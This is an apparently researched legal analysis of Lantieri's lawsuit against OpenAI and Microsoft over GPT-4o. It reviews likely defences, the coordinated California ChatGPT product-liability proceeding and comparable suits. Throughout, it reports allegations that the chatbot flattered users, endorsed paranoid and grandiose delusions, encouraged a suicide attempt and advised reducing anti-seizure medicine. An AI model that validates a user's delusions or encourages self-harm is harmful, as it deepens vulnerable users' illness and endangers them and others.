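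The jury would have difficulty deciding how much blame a psychotic person can bear. In *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a driver's sudden mental breakdown did not excuse her from liability for a crash. OpenAI could argue that the same rule should apply to a plaintiff who is at fault. Lantieri's lawyers would reply that her irrational behaviour was the injury itself, and that reducing her damages because of it would leave her uncompensated for part of the harm GPT-4o caused. They would have more trouble defending choices she made while still well, such as ignoring a relative who told her to stop.

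The companies could also argue that the leap was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family blamed a man's suicide on the defendants' threats. The court said a negligent defendant remains liable if the mental illness the defendant caused left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have held back. If psychosis drove Lantieri to leap, that distinction favours her.

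### No duty and unforeseeable harm

To win on negligence, Lantieri must show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, which is a question for the judge. OpenAI is disputing such a duty in a federal lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reported that the shooting killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

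According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI told the court in September 2026 that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Reason's article *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues similarly that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. Joshi's complaint, quoted by News From The States, says the conversations as a whole would have alerted "any thinking human". A search found no ruling on OpenAI's motion by early December.

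OpenAI's argument is weaker against Lantieri. The gunman could hide his purpose from ChatGPT, and the people he shot had no dealings with the company. Lantieri was the user, and her lawyers say she typed her paranoid thoughts into ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI didn't have to guess at a secret plan to keep the chatbot from agreeing with those thoughts.

California law also presumes that everyone owes others ordinary care. Courts make exceptions for whole types of case, using factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) that include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it and how heavy the burden of preventing it would be. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied these factors and held that Apple had no duty to lock drivers out of FaceTime, after a driver using the app crashed into a family's car and killed a child. But in that case, too,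 the injured people were not the company's users, and the driver's decision to use FaceTime at the wheel came between Apple's design and the crash.

Much will depend on whether the judge thinks OpenAI made Lantieri worse or only failed to help her. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court held that a defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a danger it didn't create unless the two have a special relationship, such as that of a school and its pupil. OpenAI could argue that Lantieri was becoming ill for reasons unrelated to GPT-4o, and that a chatbot doesn't have the relationship with its users that a psychiatrist has with patients. Her lawyers would argue that GPT-4o's replies increased the danger, in which case they wouldn't need to show a special relationship.

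OpenAI could also argue that a duty to detect users' delusions would be too burdensome and intrusive, because its staff would have to read the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, treats the possible duty to identify likely misuse as an emerging issue. Lantieri can avoid most of that dispute by arguing only that OpenAI had a duty to train and test the model carefully, which doesn't require monitoring individual users.

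The defence "We couldn't have known" is more plausible against someone who used GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, when doctors had reported hardly any cases. National Law Review says companies can no longer win with this argument, which is too strong for that period but closer to the truth for the autumn of 2025. Lantieri wouldn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted her leap, because the judge would ask whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable.

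A recent appeal ruling gives the companies some encouragement. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported in November 2026 that a California appeals court agreed that four school districts could not sue Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok for negligence over children's mental health. The ruling does limited damage to Lantieri's claim, because a school district is further removed from the harm than the person who used the product.

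### Blaming the AI under AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, rules out one way of blaming the software instead of the user. If a plaintiff says an AI system harmed her, a defendant who developed, modified or used it can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This limits how OpenAI can use the fact that nobody there wrote GPT-4o's replies or chose to send them to Lantieri.

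Under AB 316, companies can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the law would not stop OpenAI from using any of its existing arguments about earlier illness, misuse or duty.

AB 316's effect on arguments about design is harder to predict. National Law Review expects AI developers to say that defect law doesn't suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. If OpenAI in effect argued from this that GPT-4o agreed with Lantieri on its own, AB 316 should bar that argument. The judge might still let the jury hear the same facts if OpenAI used them to show that its engineers could not have foreseen the reply.

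Lantieri's lawyers have a good response in either case. If the defect they allege is a tendency, they don't need to explain any single reply. A ladder maker can't predict which ladders will break, but it can test a sample and find that too many do. Similarly, OpenAI could have tested how often GPT-4o agreed with paranoid messages, regardless of what produced each reply.

The law may not apply to conversations before 2026. California courts assume that a new statute doesn't change the consequences of past events unless its text clearly says so. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the state's Supreme Court considered a voter-approved rule that divides damages for pain and suffering by fault, and refused to apply it to an injury that happened before the vote. But in *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991), it applied new rules of trial procedure to a case about an earlier crime.

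AB 316 could be treated as either a trial rule or a change in liability. It looks like a trial rule because it limits what a defendant may argue in court. But if companies had a defence of AI autonomy before 2026, removing it would make them liable for conduct they were not liable for before. If they never had that defence, it makes no difference whether the law applies. The dates could also settle the matter, because GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026. If Lantieri's five weeks began after New Year's Day 2026, the law was in force throughout.

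### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of it, a person defamed in a Facebook comment can usually sue the commenter but not Facebook. A defendant must show that it runs an online service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the content.

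OpenAI would struggle most with the last point. Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as having provided it. ChatGPT generates its replies token by token rather than passing on messages that other people have posted, and OpenAI trained the model.

The best argument for OpenAI is that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal rejects that argument, citing law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people also rearrange words they have encountered and are still responsible if they defame someone with them. OpenAI might adapt the argument to a case about delusions by saying that the paranoid ideas came from Lantieri herself. That could protect a reply that merely repeated her words, but it would be much less convincing for a reply that told her she was right, because the chatbot added the endorsement.

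A ruling in March 2026 suggests judges may accept this distinction. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertising, a federal court in California let claims go forward on the theory that a platform's own AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter conclude that, if other courts follow, Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from liability for advertisements their AI tools produce. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that its decision doesn't bind other courts.

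Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design, as Lantieri probably does. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many disputes over conversational AI don't depend on Section 230.

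Section 230 might protect Microsoft better than OpenAI. If Lantieri sued Microsoft for running the computers that delivered GPT-4o's replies, Microsoft could argue that another company had provided the content. That argument would not help much against a claim that Microsoft carelessly approved an unsafe model, because approving a product's release is different from publishing its replies.

### Free speech and the right to listen

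The First Amendment restricts courts as well as legislatures, so a company can raise it as a defence to a claim for damages. Joshi told the Florida court in October 2026 that the amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Character Technologies made the argument more fully in *Garcia*. Courthouse News reported that the company cited earlier lawsuits blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The Osbourne case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), is especially important for Lantieri because a California appeal court decided it. The court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs because they did not incite immediate harm, and that his suicide was not a foreseeable result of them.

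Unlike a song, though, which is the same for everyone who plays it, GPT-4o wrote its replies to one woman about her own fears. Lantieri's lawyers might prefer to cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered prizes to listeners who could find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence because the case was about the danger its contest had created. Lantieri could similarly argue that sycophancy is a dangerous activity, even though it involves words.

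OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update makes it harder to defend GPT-4o's flattery as OpenAI's speech, because the company said it hadn't intended the model to behave that way. A newspaper chooses its editorials, so it can argue that a court is punishing its opinions. That argument is weaker for a company that describes its model's flattery as an accident of training.

OpenAI could avoid this difficulty by relying on its users' rights, because the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak. It would not then have to claim that GPT-4o has rights or that its replies express the company's views. Character Technologies told the court that Garcia's suit would violate the public's right to receive speech through its app. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output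 was speech, as Cheddar reported.

That left the central question open. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE urged Conway to let a higher court consider the question early, but she refused. FIRE's concern about damages has some merit, because a company that fears huge verdicts might make its chatbot refuse to discuss conspiracy theories, religious visions or paranoia, even with a worried parent or a novelist.

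This concern applies even more to the safety controls Lantieri wants. Damages would leave OpenAI free to decide how to prevent similar injuries, but an order specifying what a chatbot must say to someone with paranoid beliefs would regulate words directly. An order to test new models for sycophancy would be much easier to defend.

Judges have tended to put off these questions. In July 2026 a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a suit against Google over its AI's statements about him, but Claims Journal (2026) reported that she left several novel issues undecided. One was his claim, which he said he got from the chatbot, that Google had deliberately biased the model against him.

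### Warnings, liability caps and arbitration

People who sign up for ChatGPT accept OpenAI's terms of use. In *Raine*, OpenAI cited a clause against treating ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth", according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*.

OpenAI has had some success with such warnings. The radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a lawsuit. OpenAI relied on terms telling users that the chatbot makes up facts, but a judge let the case continue (Ballard Spahr, 2024). OpenAI won in May 2025 (Thyagarajan, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The victory is of limited use against Lantieri because OpenAI had argued that the person who received the false statement knew it was false, whereas Lantieri's case is about someone who allegedly came to believe what she read.

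OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers have also limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, so the cap would shield OpenAI from almost all liability for a brain injury.

California courts would probably not enforce the limit against every claim. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), after a car's brakes failed, the state's Supreme Court held that a dealer could not use its contract to escape strict liability for the buyer's injuries. A company also can't excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud or deliberate harm. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the court refused to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.

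The limit is therefore most dangerous to Lantieri's ordinary negligence claim, which otherwise looks like her safest. Her lawyers could cite *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), in which California's Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had made a patient sign. The court said such releases are invalid for services of great public importance when the customer has no real power to bargain. ChatGPT users can't negotiate either, but a judge may not consider a chatbot as necessary as a hospital.

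OpenAI's terms have required most American users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless they opt out within 30 days of agreeing. If Lantieri didn't opt out, OpenAI could ask the judge to send her damages claims to arbitration, but it would need to ask fairly soon. In *Quach v. Commerce Club* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that an employer had given up its right to arbitration by taking part in a lawsuit for 13 months before asking for it.

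Even a valid arbitration clause might not cover every remedy Lantieri wants. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce terms that would have prevented a customer from seeking an order to protect the public, whether in court or in arbitration. A requirement that OpenAI add safety controls for all ChatGPT users might count as such an order. Her lawyers could also argue that she was too ill to agree to the terms, but that would work only if she accepted them after becoming psychotic.

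Microsoft has a further problem, because Lantieri's agreement was with OpenAI. In September 2026, Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that Microsoft had failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims about its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, though it got their antitrust claim dismissed. Those users sued over business practices, not injuries, but in Lantieri's case Microsoft would face the same difficulty of relying on a contract it did not make.

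## Where does the case stand among the other ChatGPT lawsuits?

Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco may rule on many of these defences for dozens of plaintiffs at once. By December 1, 2026, he was handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lantieri's suit would fit among them, but a search did not confirm that it is one of the 33. The search also found no trial date, settlement or ruling on OpenAI's liability in any of the coordinated cases.

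### How the coordinated proceeding works

Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is a coordinated proceeding, in which one California judge handles similar civil cases from several courts. Each plaintiff keeps her own claim and lawyers, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position. She still has to prove that ChatGPT harmed her in particular.

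In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs petitioned the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, to bring together the seven cases they had filed on November 6 and the Raine family's suit from August. Eugene Volokh reproduced their motion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and cautioned that the motion is "a partisan presentation".

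The petitioners had to show that the cases share an important question of fact or law and that one judge could handle them more fairly and efficiently than several. They estimated that the lawyers would need to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. Without coordination, an OpenAI engineer might have to answer the same questions eight times.

In December the council assigned a judge to consider the petition, as Arnold & Porter noted. Judge Stephen Murphy held a hearing on January 30, 2026, and granted the petition on February 3. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an initial batch of 10 when the council acted in March. The written order, San Francisco Superior Court's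 *Order Re* (2026), lists 12. The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing in Connecticut, opposed it. A defendant can gain a lot from having one judge, since its executives may testify once instead of many times and it doesn't risk contradictory rulings in different counties. Edelson PC represents both opponents. The order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before the petitioners and risked losing that head start.

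Murphy also imposed a stay, or pause, until the council assigned a trial judge. The two sides still had to try to resolve existing disagreements about evidence but couldn't file motions about it. The stay also blocked any further action on a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true, so OpenAI couldn't use one to get an early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

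The judge who takes over after the stay is called the coordination trial judge, though most of the work comes before any trial. On August 4, 2026, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Rachel Lanier, one of the co-lead lawyers, also co-led the team that won $6 million from Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M.*, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The firm's undated announcement gives the number of cases as 19.

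| When | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Seven plaintiffs filed the petition | 8 |
| February 3, 2026 | Murphy granted it | 12 |
| About August 2026 | Schulman approved the lead lawyers | 19 |
| December 1, 2026 | Latest count | 33 |

The lead lawyers normally gather the evidence that all the cases share. They can request OpenAI's test results, emails and training records once on behalf of all the plaintiffs, and the petitioners expected terabytes of such material. Each plaintiff's own lawyers then focus on their client's chats and medical records, and on the people who knew the client.

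Shared rulings can be risky for a plaintiff. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, all the cases could lose their strict liability claims. He could also hold one hearing on whether the plaintiffs' experts have a sound basis for saying chatbots can cause psychosis. Losing one expert ended the *Onglyza* diabetes-drug cases. If Lantieri's case joins the other ChatGPT cases, its outcome might depend on an expert whom other plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

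Judges in large proceedings often then hold a few test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers. The verdicts bind only the people in those trials, but they give both sides an idea of what the remaining cases are worth, and settlements often follow. A few trials can still mislead by chance. If each side had an even chance of winning each trial, four independent trials would all go the same way 12.5 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴). The choice of cases also matters, because the result for a plaintiff with a shocking chat log and no medical history is a poor guide to the value of a weaker claim.

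Lantieri's suit has some features of a good test case. Her injuries are severe, and her lawyers say the case concerns five weeks of chats with one model, which would give a jury far less to read than several years of chats. Her medical history, which isn't public, could make the case much less suitable.

### Is Lantieri's suit one of the 33?

Lantieri sued in March 2026, after Murphy's order, so her suit could only have joined the coordinated proceeding as an "add-on" case. Someone has to request this, the other parties can object, and the coordination trial judge decides. A suit doesn't join automatically, even if it concerns the same product or is in the same courthouse.

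Before the January hearing, the petitioners emailed Murphy a spreadsheet that included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. He left it out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it, and said the parties could raise it with the trial judge. Knowlton's suit was probably the thirteenth case in the Daily Journal's count.

Other plaintiffs have tried to connect their cases from the start. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 6, 2026, and filed his complaint as a related action to JCCP 5431, according to Tech Observer. There is no public sign that Lantieri's lawyers did the same. MLex describes the coordinated litigation as being against OpenAI and Microsoft, but that doesn't show that her suit is included, because First County Bank had already sued Microsoft.

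Schulman would have good reasons to add her case to the coordinated cases if Lantieri or the companies asked. The petitioners told the court that all eight of their cases involved GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Lantieri's case also involves GPT-4o, but the dates of her harm are unknown. An earlier date probably wouldn't keep her out, because California courts accept large differences between coordinated cases. In *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), a judge refused to coordinate about 600 breast-implant suits because the products, warnings, defendants and injuries varied. The Court of Appeal overruled him, reasoning that the lawyers could prepare for trial better together and that the coordinating judge could deal separately with any party whose position was unusual. Microsoft could ask to be dealt with separately in this way.

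Joining would give Lantieri access to evidence about GPT-4o that one small legal team would struggle to collect, but she would have to wait while the lawyers sort out dozens of other cases. If her suit stays separate, she might reach trial sooner, though OpenAI would probably ask her judge to wait for Schulman's rulings.

### The closest cases

Five other suits concern a living user and most closely resemble Lantieri's. In the table, "core claims" means design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, plus a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The "harm" column lists allegations.

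| Plaintiff | Use of ChatGPT | Psychiatric history | Harm | Defendants | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantieri | Five weeks | Not public | Psychotic episode, seizure, brain damage | OpenAI, Microsoft | Not confirmed |
| Chesterton | From 2023 | Not found | Psychotic break, threats of harm to herself and relatives | OpenAI, Microsoft | Not found |
| Irwin | From 2023 | Autistic; no earlier mental illness reported | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, loss of his home | OpenAI, Altman | Core claims |
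| Brooks | From 2023 | None reported | Delusions | OpenAI, Altman | Core claims |
| DeCruise | Not found | Not found | Not found | OpenAI and others | Not found |
| Lines | Not found | Apparently bipolar disorder | Worsened delusions, near-fatal injuries | OpenAI, Altman | Core claims, negligent undertaking |

DeCruise's row is nearly empty because a search found his case number in San Diego but no account of the facts. His suit, like Irwin's and Brooks's, is one of the twelve in Murphy's order. It is unclear whether the Chesterton, Lines or Lantieri suits have since joined them.

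Irwin and Brooks both used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks for a long time before the trouble began, which Lantieri may not have done. Irwin, a cybersecurity worker, discovered ChatGPT through his job and used it for coding and research, according to Tech Justice Law (2025). Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, Canada, started with emails and other work tasks. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case describes nearly two years in which ChatGPT was a useful tool, until it changed without warning.

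This gives Brooks's lawyers a rough before-and-after comparison. He used ChatGPT safely for a long time and came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough only after OpenAI had altered the model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because his life or the way he used the chatbot may have changed around the same time. By published accounts, the harmful conversations took about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025, or some 14 hours a day, far more than work emails would take.

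Three weeks of intense chatting is even shorter than Lantieri's five. The public summary of her case doesn't make clear whether she had used ChatGPT before those weeks. If she hadn't, she would have no record of safe use, but it would be easier to compare the dates of her first message and first symptoms.

Chesterton's case is the closest to Lantieri's in its defendants and in the psychotic break itself. Chesterton's lawyers say she became agitated and threatened to harm herself and members of her family after ChatGPT reinforced her delusional beliefs, NJBIZ reported. If the logs confirm that she kept asking ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions, she has evidence that she tried to limit the conversation and failed. Nothing public shows whether Lantieri tried to limit hers.

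Lines's suit is closest to Lantieri's in the severity of the injuries. Lines is a 34-year-old Californian, according to Tech Justice Law, and his suit appears to be the one covered in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The man in that article, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

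A known disorder makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT started the illness, but explicitly encouraging a suicide attempt would connect the chatbot to the injury much more directly than anything public in Lantieri's case. Her lawyers say GPT-4o validated her paranoid thoughts, but they don't say it told her to leap from a vehicle. If her chats contain no such suggestion, the link between the chatbot and her injury will depend on her state of mind at the time.

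Irwin's and Brooks's cases are better than Lines's for testing whether a chatbot can make a previously well person delusional. But Irwin is autistic, and OpenAI's experts might cite research that has found psychosis to be more common among autistic people. That wouldn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause, but it could lead to an argument about whether he was already vulnerable.

Some of these plaintiffs live outside California. Brooks lives in Canada, and Chesterton works in Pennsylvania. They can sue OpenAI in San Francisco, where it is based, but a judge may have to decide whether another place's law governs part of a claim. The same question would arise for Lantieri if she lives in another state. Different rules on strict liability or damages could lead to different outcomes in otherwise similar cases.

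### When the victim never used ChatGPT

First County Bank is suing as executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Soelberg had been using GPT-4o, Insurance Journal reported, and his mother took no part in the conversations. ChatGPT allegedly treated his suspicions as true, including one that someone had tried to drug him at a Marriott hotel. Courthouse News quotes an allegation that ChatGPT cast him as "a warrior with divine purpose" in a world of conspiracies and attempts to kill him.

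In the Adams case, GPT-4o allegedly behaved much as Lantieri's lawyers describe, but the legal problems are nearly the reverse. Adams never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the company can't easily hold her estate to a limit on damages or a promise to arbitrate. OpenAI also can't say that she misused ChatGPT or ignored its warnings. But a man who was not acting for OpenAI chose to kill her, so the bank has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger and that the danger to her was foreseeable.

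Lantieri was the user, so she doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a third party, but she faces the contract defences and the argument that she was partly at fault. A win for First County Bank would help her considerably, because a court that protects bystanders from a user's delusions would probably also protect the user. A loss might not hurt her much if the court decided only that OpenAI owed no duty to third parties.

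In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit that Soelberg's estate brought over Soelberg's own death. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that the judge rejected the defendants' argument that this suit and the state one were improper "forum shopping", or looking for the friendliest court.

One of Seeborg's reasons is relevant to Lantieri. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and he noted that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal. By the same logic, evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users would not necessarily show that it knew about a danger to paranoid users. Reports of users who became delusional would help Lantieri more, even if those users never hurt themselves.

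### What the similarities can show

If GPT-4o told people who had never met that they were uniquely important or that others were plotting against them, that would suggest the pattern came partly from the model, because a common design is a simpler explanation than several unrelated accidents. The evidence would be stronger because the users began with such different subjects. Brooks was interested in mathematics, Chesterton wanted to learn about autism, and Soelberg feared a conspiracy.

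But the argument depends on the chats rather than the number of complaints. Tech Justice Law helped prepare the Raines' original complaint before filing later suits with another firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center. The petition for coordination lists allegedly dangerous features, starting with "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", a phrase that had already appeared in the Raines' complaint. The petitioners cite the shared allegations as a reason to coordinate the cases, but the same lawyers helped write them.

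Suppose a complaint's account of events is twice as likely to appear if GPT-4o had a general tendency to endorse delusions as if it didn't. Each independent account then doubles the odds that the tendency was real, so five multiply them by 2⁵, or 32. If all five repeat one original account, they only double the odds. Real complaints fall somewhere in between, since lawyers can copy a paragraph about OpenAI's safety testing but not a client's chat history.

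The petition's use of a template also obscures differences between the cases. Its summaries use the phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" for all eight people, including Adam Raine, although his parents' suit is mainly about suicide. They list wrongful-death claims for Irwin and Hannah Madden, two plaintiffs who are alive, and give Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. These are probably clerical errors, but they are a reason to check a lawyer's summary against the complaint and, where possible, the medical records.

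Selection is a bigger problem than copying. The two firms said they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants, and a firm tends to choose the people with the worst injuries and the most damaging chats. It has no reason to sue for someone whom GPT-4o persuaded to see a doctor. If every complaint contains extreme flattery, that may be because the lawyers were looking for it. To learn how often the model behaved this way, experts would need a representative sample of conversations, including many that ended well. OpenAI has those records, and the coordinated proceeding could be a way to get them, with suitable privacy protections.

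The other cases may help more with proving notice, meaning what OpenAI knew about a danger and when. In *Ault*, the gearbox case, California's Supreme Court also said that evidence of other accidents can help prove a defect or a company's knowledge of one if the circumstances are similar and not too remote. Hebert alleges that he sent OpenAI four warnings about suicide in 2025 and got no response. Any that arrived before Lantieri's five weeks could help show what OpenAI knew, though they were about suicide, not paranoia.

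A lawsuit also puts a company on notice of the danger it describes, even if the allegations later prove wrong. The Raines sued in August 2025, and seven more plaintiffs followed that November. If Lantieri's conversations took place in the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI already faced formal accusations that GPT-4o was reinforcing people's delusions. None of those suits existed in early 2025, so if the conversations took place then, her lawyers would need older emails, support requests or test results to show that OpenAI had notice.

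None of this shows what caused Lantieri's own episode. A pattern across 33 cases could make it more believable that GPT-4o can harm someone in her position, but she might still have been ill before she began using it, or its replies to her might have been quite different from those in the other cases.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The case was in federal court for part of the summer before a judge sent it back, Dickerson reported in September (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General did not name Microsoft as a defendant.

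Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share outside lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Lawsuits from eight attorneys general are a sign of political pressure on OpenAI, but because of the shared text, they are not evidence that eight separate investigations reached the same conclusion.

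The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In such consumer-protection cases, a state can often win by proving that the company misled people, without proving that the product made any particular person ill. The usual remedies are civil penalties, which go to the government, and orders to change the product or its marketing.

If the states won, Lantieri would still have to prove what caused her injuries, but the states could obtain some of the safety controls she wants. They have experience with this kind of case, since Meta settled similar claims with state attorneys general in August 2026. If OpenAI made a similar deal, a California judge might see less need to order such controls in Lantieri's case, though her claim for damages would remain.

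### The newer private suits

The private suits of October 2026 cover a wider range of harms than the early ones. Tech Justice Law announced three in San Francisco on October 16. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and the other two, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, concern harm to mental health (Tech Justice Law (2026)). In the same week, other lawyers filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce her anti-seizure medicine.

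The class action challenges a business practice on behalf of a large group, so its lawyers don't need to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's psychosis. The epilepsy case is an injury claim like Lantieri's, but it concerns medical advice. If the allegations are true, the link between the chatbot's reply and the death may be easier to prove, because doctors understand the effects of stopping anti-seizure medicine much better than the effects of talking to a chatbot.

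The Habib case is among the 33, and it extends the proceeding beyond GPT-4o. Mathias's father says that his son first expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026 and died in April. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, so a newer model must have answered him. The family's lawyers will have to identify a defect in that model, and evidence about GPT-4o's rushed tests or the April 2025 update may be of little use to them. The case could undermine OpenAI's argument that it has already dealt with the problem by retiring GPT-4o. For Lantieri, the lead lawyers may have to divide their attention between the model she used and the ones OpenAI still sells.
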